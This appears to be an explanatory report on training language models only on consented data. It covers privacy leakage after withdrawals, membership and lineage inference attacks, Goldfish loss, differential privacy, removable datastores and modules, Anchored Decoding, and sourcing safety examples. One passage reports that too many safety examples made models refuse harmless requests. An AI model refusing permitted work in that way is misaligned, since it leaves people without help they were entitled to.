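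Ben's note hides whether the hospital used Ana's, but it makes anything the two notes have in common easier to extract. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a small language model on random halves of 1,500 questions and answers, some of which had near-copies in the set. Training on a record changed the model's prediction of that record about a third as much when the record had near-copies as when it was unique. But when asked the original questions, the models gave answers that overlapped more with the true ones for records with near-copies (BLEU 0.36) than for unique records (0.07). If both notes name the same small clinic, Ben's withdrawal makes that name harder to extract.

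### Removing the most exposed images

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested what happens to the remaining records when the most exposed ones leave. They trained 200,000 image classifiers on random halves of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. For each picture, they could then compare the confidence of models that had trained on it with that of models that had not, and use the difference to guess whether a given model had trained on the picture. They measured a picture's exposure by how often this guess was right, or by the attacker's advantage over chance:

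advantage = 2 × accuracy − 1

They removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures, which were mostly atypical or mislabelled, and repeated the procedure with the other 45,000. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

In a test that allowed one false alarm per 10,000 pictures, the attack originally detected 1.5% of all training pictures, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would later remain. After the other pictures were removed, the rate for those 45,000 rose to 0.6%, which shows that a picture's exposure can change with the rest of the training set. For a model trained on half of the 45,000, the increase means roughly 135 detectable pictures instead of 22. A developer could truthfully report that removal had cut the overall detection rate by more than half, from 1.5% to 0.6%, even though the attack now detected the remaining pictures about six times as often.

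The smaller dataset doesn't explain the rise. When Carlini and colleagues instead removed either 5,000 random pictures or the 5,000 least exposed, the attack worked almost exactly as well as before. Measurement noise was negligible, and the effect persisted after they deleted duplicates. They also tested whether removing memorized pictures frees capacity for the model to memorize others. They replaced the removed pictures with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from another collection, which the model would also have to memorize. This did not noticeably protect the remaining 45,000.

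Their explanation is that a picture is unusual only in comparison with others. Once the most unusual pictures are removed, the next most unusual become the outliers. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, show this clearly because the boundary they draw between two classes depends only on the examples nearest to it. If someone deletes those examples, the next nearest determine the boundary and become exposed in turn.

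The effect is local. Carlini and colleagues picked the ten pictures without duplicates whose exposure had risen most. The attacker's average advantage on these had risen from 0.42 to 0.80, which is equivalent to an increase in accuracy from 71% to 90%. They then put the 5,000 pictures back and, for each target, removed only the 25 that did most to hide it. They did the same for ten random pictures and ten that had been very safe.

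| Target pictures | Removed | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with the largest rise | The 5,000 most exposed | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| The same ten | 25 chosen for each target | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Ten random | 25 chosen for each target | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Ten initially safe | 25 chosen for each target | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The first row shows an extreme because the researchers chose those pictures for their large increases. For a random picture, removing even its 25 most protective neighbours made only a modest difference. The closest match to Ana and Ben is a separate test on five pictures that had duplicates, in which removing one or two duplicates raised the advantage by an average of 42 percentage points.

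Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found a broader rise across all the retained pictures. After they removed some training pictures and retrained from scratch, a simpler attack correctly labelled 90.9% of the remaining CIFAR-10 pictures as training data, up from 80.3%. They suggest that the model fits the remaining pictures more closely once it no longer has to fit the others. However, these percentages count only pictures that were in the training data, so they would also rise if the attack labelled more pictures as training data whether or not they were.

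### Training on a chosen subset

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, kept only 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, chosen either at random or by a method that favours pictures a model learns and then forgets during training. To measure the risk to the most exposed records, they planted mislabelled pictures and counted how many an attacker could detect with one false alarm per 1,000.

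The model trained on the forgettable pictures was more accurate than the one trained on random pictures, 92.57% against 90.56%, but it leaked much more. The forgetting method kept 74% of the mislabelled pictures, while random selection kept about 40%. The attack detected 73% of all the mislabelled pictures with the forgetting method's subset, so it must have detected almost every one that the method kept. With the full dataset, it detected all of them. A model trained on the full dataset with differential privacy was 90.36% accurate and exposed only 9% of the mislabelled pictures.

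Some ordinary pictures that were very safe in the full dataset also became much easier to detect in the chosen 20,000. Training on less than half as many pictures may explain part of this, since Zhao and Zhang did not separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of losing particular neighbours.

They also tested dataset distillation, which replaces a dataset with a much smaller set of artificial pictures. A program adjusts a set of starting pictures until a model trained on them behaves much like one trained on the original dataset. The privacy of the result depended heavily on the starting pictures.

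| Distillation method | Starting pictures | Accuracy | Mislabelled pictures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the distribution of features | Private | 84.3% | 18.0% |
| Matching the distribution of features | From outside | 75.0% | 0.2% |
| Matching gradients | Private | 84.4% | 17.7% |
| Matching the course of training | Private | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Matching the course of training | From outside | 80.4% | 0.2% |

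Guessing would detect 0.1%. In the first row, the risk fell almost entirely on the pictures used as starting points. The attack detected 89% of the mislabelled ones among them and 0.16% of the others. The fourth row has a fairly low detection rate, but its "artificial" pictures were nearly identical to the private ones they started from, so anyone who saw them would see the originals. A low detection rate is therefore poor evidence of privacy if the developer also publishes the distilled data.

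In another experiment, Zhao and Zhang trained one model to imitate another, using only generated pictures. The imitating model never trained on a private picture, but the attack still detected 43% of the mislabelled ones. Developers who remove withdrawn data from their own corpus could undo some of the protection by training their model to imitate one that used that data.

### Records that were considered and left out

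Training data can also expose people whose records were considered but left out. If a clinic trains a model on some of the records of people it screened for HIV, the fact that someone's record was considered is sensitive, because it reveals that they were screened. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Lineage Inference* that an attacker who sees only the selected records, and no model, can often work out which other records the developer considered and dropped.

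Many selection methods choose records to represent the ones they discard. The discarded records therefore influence which others stay, and this leaves a trace in the result. In a preliminary test, a model trained on such a selection had noticeably different confidence on discarded records than on records that were never considered. There was no noticeable difference when the selection was random.

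Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoLA*, turned this into an attack that reruns the selection on many overlapping groups of records. If a record appears in *n* groups and the method selects it *t* times, its score is

score = 1/(1 + e^−(*t* − *n*/2))

A record selected in nine of ten groups scores 0.98, and one selected in three of the ten scores 0.12. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the selection method and the share of pictures kept tried to rank pictures the developer had considered above pictures it had not. The attacker succeeded 97% of the time when the developer kept 60% of the pictures, and 61% when it kept 20%. Attacks based on the model's output did little better than chance in both cases.

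*CoLA* also reports a success rate above 80% on a small language model when the attacker doesn't know the selection method. This figure needs more caution because the two sets of texts evidently differed in vocabulary, which may have made them easier to tell apart. A baseline that uses only the words a text contains beat all the other attacks in the comparison, and the *CoLA* attack itself groups texts by similarity, without needing the model's answers.

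An opt-out filter should leak much less in this way. It removes each site based on that site's own robots.txt file, and doesn't choose the remaining pages to represent the removed ones. The risk returns if the developer then selects the most informative part of the permitted text, as many do.

Withdrawal after training carries a different risk, because an attacker who can compare the old model with the new one may be able to tell whose data was removed. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 70 million parameters on short texts, then retrained it without a random 2% of them. They then tried to sort texts into removed, retained and never used. They scored 71 out of 100 for recognising the removed texts, on a measure that balances missed texts against false alarms. The model had badly overfitted, with 99% accuracy on its training texts and 46% on new ones, so this was an easy case.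 *Data Lineage Inference* points out that this kind of detection can also help the people concerned prove that a company collected their data when the company is reluctant to admit it.

### Whether the people who leave were hiding the others

The onion effect applies to consent only if the people who withdraw are disproportionately those whose records hide someone else's. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people who appear most at risk may be the most likely to ask for removal. This is plausible where a hospital tells patients how exposed they are, but the paper has no data on who withdraws.

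Web opt-outs depend largely on the kind of site and on platform defaults, rather than on how unusual a person's record is. If a random 8% of records were removed, a person would lose on average two of their 25 most protective neighbours. Carlini and colleagues had to remove all 25 to produce the increases in their table.

Refusal by whole sites could help or harm privacy. If a forum for patients with a rare disease blocks AI crawlers, all its members' posts leave together, so no member becomes easier to single out. But someone who described the same disease on a personal blog may now be the only such patient in the corpus. The premise that withdrawals expose those who remain is therefore strongest for individual withdrawals from a small, sensitive dataset, and weakest for site-wide blocks through robots.txt.

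### From image classifiers to language models

Image classifiers usually train on the same pictures many times (200 in Zhao and Zhang's experiments), while large language models often train on most of their text only once. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied the same type of attack as Carlini and colleagues to language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. After one pass through the amount of text recommended for each model's size, the attack rated a training text as more likely to be training data than an unseen text 55% to 70% of the time. It required 128 extra models for comparison, which few attackers could afford to train at the scale of a commercial system.

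Hayes and colleagues trained one 44-million-parameter model on all the text once and another on half of it twice, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The attack's success rate rose from 62% to 74% with repetition. This tests a repeated corpus more directly than Hubble does, and suggests that a developer who makes up for withdrawn text by repeating the rest leaves the people who remain more exposed. But the half was chosen at random, so the increase can't be attributed to whose text was removed.

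Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) reported the only direct test of the onion effect in language models, in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron archive, each one once. They gave the model 25,000 fixed prompts, collected every address it produced, deleted those addresses from the data and trained again from the original model. The new model produced addresses that the first one hadn't. They repeated the process, and new addresses stopped appearing only after the fourth round.

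Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also caused others to leak that hadn't before, unlike in the image experiments. Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain this, because models retrained on the unchanged data leaked fewer addresses in all five trials. The newly leaked addresses had already been close to leaking in the first model.

The same paper contains evidence for the opposite effect. When Borkar and colleagues added more addresses to the data, the ones already there usually leaked more, by up to about 7.5 times. A model trained on half the addresses produced 57 of them, and one trained on all of them produced 283. Other people's names can also trigger a leak. The researchers found 177 addresses that became extractable only after the model had trained on later text, and when they removed the later passages with overlapping names, all but ten stopped leaking.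 Withdrawals could therefore reduce the total number of leaks even if a few people's addresses leak for the first time. (The experiments on adding addresses sampled the model's output more randomly than those on deleting them, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.)

Removing some records doesn't always expose others. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, combined differential privacy with a filter that drops outliers during training. In a check on pictures of handwritten digits, dropping the outliers did not expose any other record to a comparable degree.

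Other people's withdrawals probably make no measurable difference to the privacy of someone who appears once in a huge corpus that the developer trains on once. They can matter when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small set of personal records. An openly licensed corpus that a developer trains on many times falls somewhere in between, and nobody has tested the onion effect on one.

### What the people who leave owe the others

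Suppose a hospital's training data includes twelve patients with a rare disease, and eleven of them withdraw. The hospital had told the twelfth that her record was hard to detect, but the withdrawals have made it easy. It is unclear whether her risk should count against the others' right to leave.

The argument for ignoring it is that the eleven never agreed to have their data protect hers. Making them stay would burden people who may have had more to lose than she did. In the onion experiment, the pictures removed were the most exposed. The hospital also chose to train a model that leaks, and it has other ways to protect her. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025), for example, proposes extra protection during training for the most vulnerable records.

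A duty to keep one's data in the training set would also be hard to apply consistently. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, some people's data hid others and some exposed them. If people had to keep their data in whenever it protected someone, they should presumably have to remove it whenever it endangered someone, and nobody could tell which duty applied to them without training many models.

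The argument for counting the risk is that the twelfth patient didn't agree to it either. She consented to be one of twelve, partly because of a test that no longer holds. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) points out that a model can pass a test of anonymity under European data protection guidelines, but the result can stop being valid when the data changes. Some of the people who remain can't leave, like the debtor in a court record, who has no say under copyright rules. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could expose a particular person by requesting the deletion of carefully chosen records, though the attacker would need some control over those records.

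These are good reasons to regulate how a developer carries out withdrawals, but they do little to justify refusing them. The hospital could process requests in batches, repeat its privacy tests before releasing each new model, and check for groups of requests that seem to single someone out. It should also tell the twelfth patient that her risk has changed and offer her the chance to withdraw too, even though the model would then lose its last example of the disease.

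## Methods that respect consent and limit the losses

A developer who trains only on permitted text can still reduce the resulting losses, but each method addresses only one kind. Some limit how much the model memorizes, and others supply missing knowledge or safety examples. Several also require permission themselves, which is easy to overlook when they are described as fixes for consent.

### Leaving tokens out of the training objective

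Removing duplicates, adding more text and placing sensitive records early in training all reduce memorization, but a developer with a small corpus has no more text to add and little control over the training order. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) instead changes what the model learns from each passage. In ordinary training, the loss for a passage is the log loss averaged over all its tokens.

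The Goldfish loss skips about one token in *k*:

Goldfish loss = −(1/|*G*|) Σ *Gᵢ* log *P*(*xᵢ* | all earlier tokens)

*Gᵢ* is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still uses skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. When it starts to reproduce the passage, it has to fill each gap without that training, and a wrong prediction usually makes the output diverge from the original.

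Suppose a model has memorized a passage so well that it gets each token right 99.9% of the time. It would reproduce 256 tokens in a row without a mistake 77% of the time. If training skipped every third token and the model guessed those correctly 95% of the time, it would do so only about 1% of the time.

Training must skip the same tokens in every copy of a text, or the model could learn from one copy what training skipped in another. Hans and colleagues therefore decide whether to skip a token by using a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the preceding *h* tokens into a number. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training, and none when training skipped one token in four.

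Apertus uses a much lighter setting that skips 2% of tokens and hashes the preceding 50. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in its training data up to 128 times each, then gave the finished models the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. The average overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for books the models had never seen, regardless of how often the passage had appeared. The 70-billion-parameter model tended to repeat itself when it always chose the most likely token, which could have artificially lowered the scores. But the overlap was just as low with more random sampling, which stopped the repetition.

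No full-size Apertus was trained without the Goldfish loss, but *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports a smaller controlled comparison, also with 2% of tokens skipped. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 for most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4 and did about as well on standard benchmarks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that skipping half the tokens also worked in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, although copying rose slightly in the largest one.

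Apertus did copy much of the text in 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, with an overlap of at least 0.7. All 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions. The planted books had a line break about every 21 tokens, so a web copy with different line breaks produced different hashes and gaps. A person whose details appear on several sites with different layouts could lose protection in the same way.

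These tests used long passages, but personal details are short. If each token is skipped independently with probability 1/*k*, the chance that a string of *n* tokens has no gaps is (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ. For a ten-token postal address, that is 82% at Apertus's setting and 6% when one token in four is skipped. A model could therefore give someone's address from a web page even if it couldn't recite the page. Replacing such details with markers, as Apertus's developers did for some kinds, protects them more directly.

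The Goldfish loss doesn't prevent attackers from detecting whether a text was in the training data either. In a test on passages repeated 50 times, one membership attack still detected over 60% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The method also requires more text. Hans and colleagues skipped one token in four when computing the loss, so they needed 26.7 billion tokens to get the training signal that 20 billion would normally give. Apertus's setting requires only about 2% more text, which even a developer with a small corpus could manage.

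### What a privacy guarantee covers

Differential privacy comes with a proof. A training method has this property, with limits ε and δ, if for any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible resulting models,

*P*(result in the set, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × *P*(result in the set, second dataset) + δ

Smaller values mean stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on every training update and adding random noise.

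When Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, its developers knew of no larger open model pretrained with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that the privacy limits are ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring the tiny δ, this means that access to the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a particular sequence was in the training data by at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who starts out 1% sure can end up at most about 7% sure, and one who starts out 50% sure can reach at most about 88%.

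The guarantee covers each sequence separately, but one person may appear in many. For someone who appears in *n* sequences, the factor e^ε becomes e^(*n*ε). With five sequences, that is about 22,000, which gives almost no protection. Repeated copies count separately, and the developers sampled some documents up to seven times. In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model has essentially not learned a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact found in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data together where it is clear which data belongs to whom.

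VaultGemma's developers found no memorization when they tested about a million training samples. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested harder cases, passages that appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a model with twice as many parameters trained on the same mixture without the privacy method. Repeated text leaks the most, but the privacy guarantee doesn't cover it, so these results don't breach the guarantee.

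The cost in accuracy is high, especially for facts.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles on science topics and checked the claims automatically. About 40% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50% for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which was released in 2019, before the articles existed.

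In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each appeared. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch to be learned, and with ε at 13 or lower the model learned none, even those that appeared 900 times over the whole run. Privately trained models also tend to spread their probability over more possible next words, so they often fill in something false rather than omit what they failed to learn. This is a bigger problem for a restricted corpus, which may already lack rare facts.

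Differentially private training also takes a lot of text. According to its published settings, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a corpus of 13 trillion. With a smaller corpus, each sequence takes part in a larger share of the updates, so developers with less text, who are the most likely to repeat it, would have to add more noise for the same privacy guarantee.

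Fine-tuning with differential privacy needs far less computation, but it can still reduce accuracy substantially. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with ε at 8, its accuracy fell from 90% to 77% at sorting news by topic, and from 80% to 48% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task where guessing would give about 33%.

### Keeping restricted text where a developer can remove it

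Neither method replaces the knowledge lost when owners refuse consent. A developer could instead get their permission to use the text in a way that makes it easy to remove later. In 2023, Sewon Min, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues built a system called SILO. They trained a language model on 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put other text in a searchable datastore that the model never trains on.

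The datastore records, for each position in the stored text, a numerical summary of the preceding words and the token that came next. As SILO writes, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and sees which tokens followed them. It then mixes these with the model's own prediction:

*P*(next token) = *λ* × *P*(model) + (1 − *λ*) × *P*(datastore)

For example, a model that has rarely seen a new drug's name might give it a probability of 2%, while 60% of the similar passages in the datastore continue with that name. If *λ* is 0.7, the combined probability is about 19%. If the publisher withdraws the article, the developer deletes its entries and the probability falls back towards 2% without retraining.

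On kinds of text that the permitted corpus covered poorly, the datastore closed about 90% of the gap in next-word prediction between SILO and a model trained on the Pile. Better prediction doesn't always mean better answers, though. In 2024, Shangyi Geng, Wenting Zhao and Alexander Rush found that this type of datastore helps with tasks that depend on memory but not with reasoning that combines several pieces of information.

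Storing text separately also doesn't make it private. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models leaked private details from such datastores more readily than ordinary models leaked their training data. Adding text to a datastore also still requires the owner's consent. The crawler figures suggest that some owners who refuse training allow live lookups, but copying an article into a permanent datastore is a different use. SILO makes permission easier to withdraw, which could make owners more willing to give it.

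FlexOlmo, which Weijia Shi, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues presented in 2025, suits data owners who would let a model learn from their text but don't want to hand it over. Each owner receives a copy of a shared public model and trains an extra module on their own data, keeping the shared parts fixed so that the module works with everyone else's. The developer combines the modules, and a routing component selects which ones to use for each token. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes their module.

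The researchers tested versions with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks, using datasets that stood in for private collections such as news and academic papers. Adding the modules improved on the public model by a relative 41% on average. The combined model also beat one trained on all the data at once with the same amount of computing, so keeping the datasets separate didn't seem to hurt performance much.

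A publisher can withdraw its whole collection by removing its module, but a patient described in one article can't have just that article removed unless someone retrains the module. An owner with only a few hundred pages probably can't train a useful module. A module's weights can also reveal some of its training text, so an owner with sensitive data might need differential privacy as well.

### Anchored Decoding

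In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) limit a model's output instead of its training data. They pair a large model trained on mixed-licence text with a small one trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text. They trained the small model, TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion parameters, on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile.

At each step, both models give probabilities for the next token. The method measures how far a combined distribution *p* departs from the small model's distribution *s*:

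divergence = Σ *p*(*y*) × ln[*p*(*y*)/*s*(*y*)]

It then picks the distribution closest to the large model's that keeps this divergence within an allowance. The result is always a weighted blend,

*p*(*y*) ∝ *s*(*y*)^*w* × *r*(*y*)^(1−*w*)

where *r* is the large model's distribution and *w* is between 0 and 1. When the two models roughly agree, *w* is 0 and the large model decides alone.

Suppose the large model is reproducing a novel and gives the next word a probability of 99%, while the small model gives it 1%. If only that word and one alternative matter, an equal blend gives the word 50% and uses about 1.6 units of the allowance. The large model alone would get 20 such words in a row right 82% of the time, but the blend would do so about once in a million attempts.

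Copying tends to begin early in an answer. The method therefore starts with a smaller allowance if the prompt looks like something the large model has memorized, which gives the small model more control over the first words. The method also saves any unused allowance for later.

He and colleagues looked for settings that closed at least 75% of the gap between how much the two models copied from 16 copyrighted novels. With the best such setting, TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B together wrote biographies in which 53% of the claims were supported, compared with 9% for TinyComma alone. The fluency score was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for TinyComma alone. Text generation was only about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone.

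The method guarantees that the total divergence stays within a chosen budget, but this limit can be weak for long passages. If the small model gives a 200-token passage a probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰, a budget averaging one unit per token would still let the blend produce that passage up to a third of the time. The measured drop in copying is better evidence than the guarantee. The researchers also warn that the method may suppress rare facts, because a fact that only the large model has learned looks much like a memorized sentence.

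Anchored Decoding still gets most of its knowledge from Llama 3.1, a model trained without full permission. Owners who refused permission have no more say over that model than before. The method may be a sensible safeguard for a company that already uses such a model, but calling the result a consented model would be misleading.

### Safety examples that people agreed to supply

Developers can replace missing examples of harmful requests more easily than missing knowledge, because they need relatively few examples. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, made Llama models considerably safer. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

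Developers can pay people to write adversarial prompts. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published nearly 39,000 conversations in which paid workers tried to get a chatbot to say something harmful. A consent-based developer could commission text like the workers' messages. Anthropic's own models wrote the replies, so a developer whose consent rule also covers model-generated text would have to replace them.

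The cost depends mostly on how many languages the developer wants to cover. If a person needs 15 minutes to write and check an example, 2,000 examples in each of 20 languages take 10,000 hours, or five to six years of full-time work for one person. A government or a large company can afford that, but most university groups can't. The work can also be distressing, so the people doing it should be able to stop or to decline particular subjects.

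Volunteers have produced collections on a similar scale. More than 13,500 people contributed to OpenAssistant, released in 2023. It has about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, and people wrote both the requests and the replies. The Aya project followed in 2024 with about 204,000 examples in 65 languages from some 3,000 contributors. Both collections are mainly about general helpfulness, so a developer would still need to commission examples of dangerous requests. Volunteers also aren't a cross-section of the public. Among OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey, most were men and the median age was 26.

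Synthetic data is much cheaper, and most recent safety datasets rely on it. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers that Bianchi's team used. Whether such model-written text satisfies a consent rule depends on the rule's purpose.

Synthetic text keeps documents whose owners refused consent out of the corpus, as long as the generating model hasn't copied them. It doesn't address the objection of owners who refused because they didn't want AI companies to benefit from their work without asking, since the new model learns from the outputs of a model trained on that work. It also doesn't protect privacy where the generating model can pass on traces of its training records.

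It also matters how much of the original authors' work passes through the generating model into the new examples. A two-sentence refusal to explain how to make a bomb owes very little to any particular author, but a thousand worked medical explanations could contain much of what the model learned from the textbooks of a publisher that refused consent. A developer could reasonably accept the first and reject the second, but should then say that the rule has an exception. A stricter alternative is to have a model such as Comma, which was trained on permitted text, write drafts for people to correct. Its drafts would probably be poor, so this might save little time over writing the examples by hand.

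### A health service whose publishers have opted out

Suppose a national health service wants an assistant that answers clinicians' questions. The service can train it on openly licensed trial reports, official guidelines and a modest amount of general text, but the main medical publishers have opted out. The service also holds millions of patient records.

| Loss or risk | Choice | What remains unsolved |
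|---|---|---|
| Treatment facts found mainly in the refused journals | Buy a licence to search the articles, without training on them | Some publishers may refuse this too |
| Word-for-word copying of guidelines repeated in training | Goldfish loss | Short details and slightly different copies |
| Exposure of patients | Keep records out of training, and let authorized staff look up one patient at a time | The assistant could still misuse or reveal a record it has looked up |
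| Too few examples of dangerous requests | Pay clinicians to write refusals and helpful answers to similar but harmless questions | Cost, and coverage of smaller languages |

Differentially private pretraining would be a poor choice here. It would protect journal articles and guidelines that are already public, and it would most damage the model's knowledge of rare diseases and unusual drug reactions, which appear only a few times in the data. Differential privacy would make more sense if the service later needs to fine-tune on patient notes, for instance to recognise local abbreviations. The guarantee should then cover all the notes about a patient together, because a patient with a long illness may have hundreds.

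Anchored Decoding would give the assistant more medical knowledge, but it would bring in a model that may have been trained on the refused journals. It might also weaken the large model's influence on the rare facts a clinician is asking about.

One publisher might offer a training licence instead of a search licence. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that adding medical text late in training can help, and an assistant trained on the publisher's material might reason about it better than it would from search results. But the service couldn't easily remove what the model had learned if the licence ended. Search is also the better choice for dosages and drug warnings, because they change often.

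Before release, the service should test the assistant separately on the subjects that the refusing publishers cover most, with search on and off, because good average calibration could hide overconfidence on those subjects. If a publisher withdraws from the search licence, the service can delete that publisher's articles the same day, but the assistant must be able to tell a clinician that it has no reliable source for the dose.
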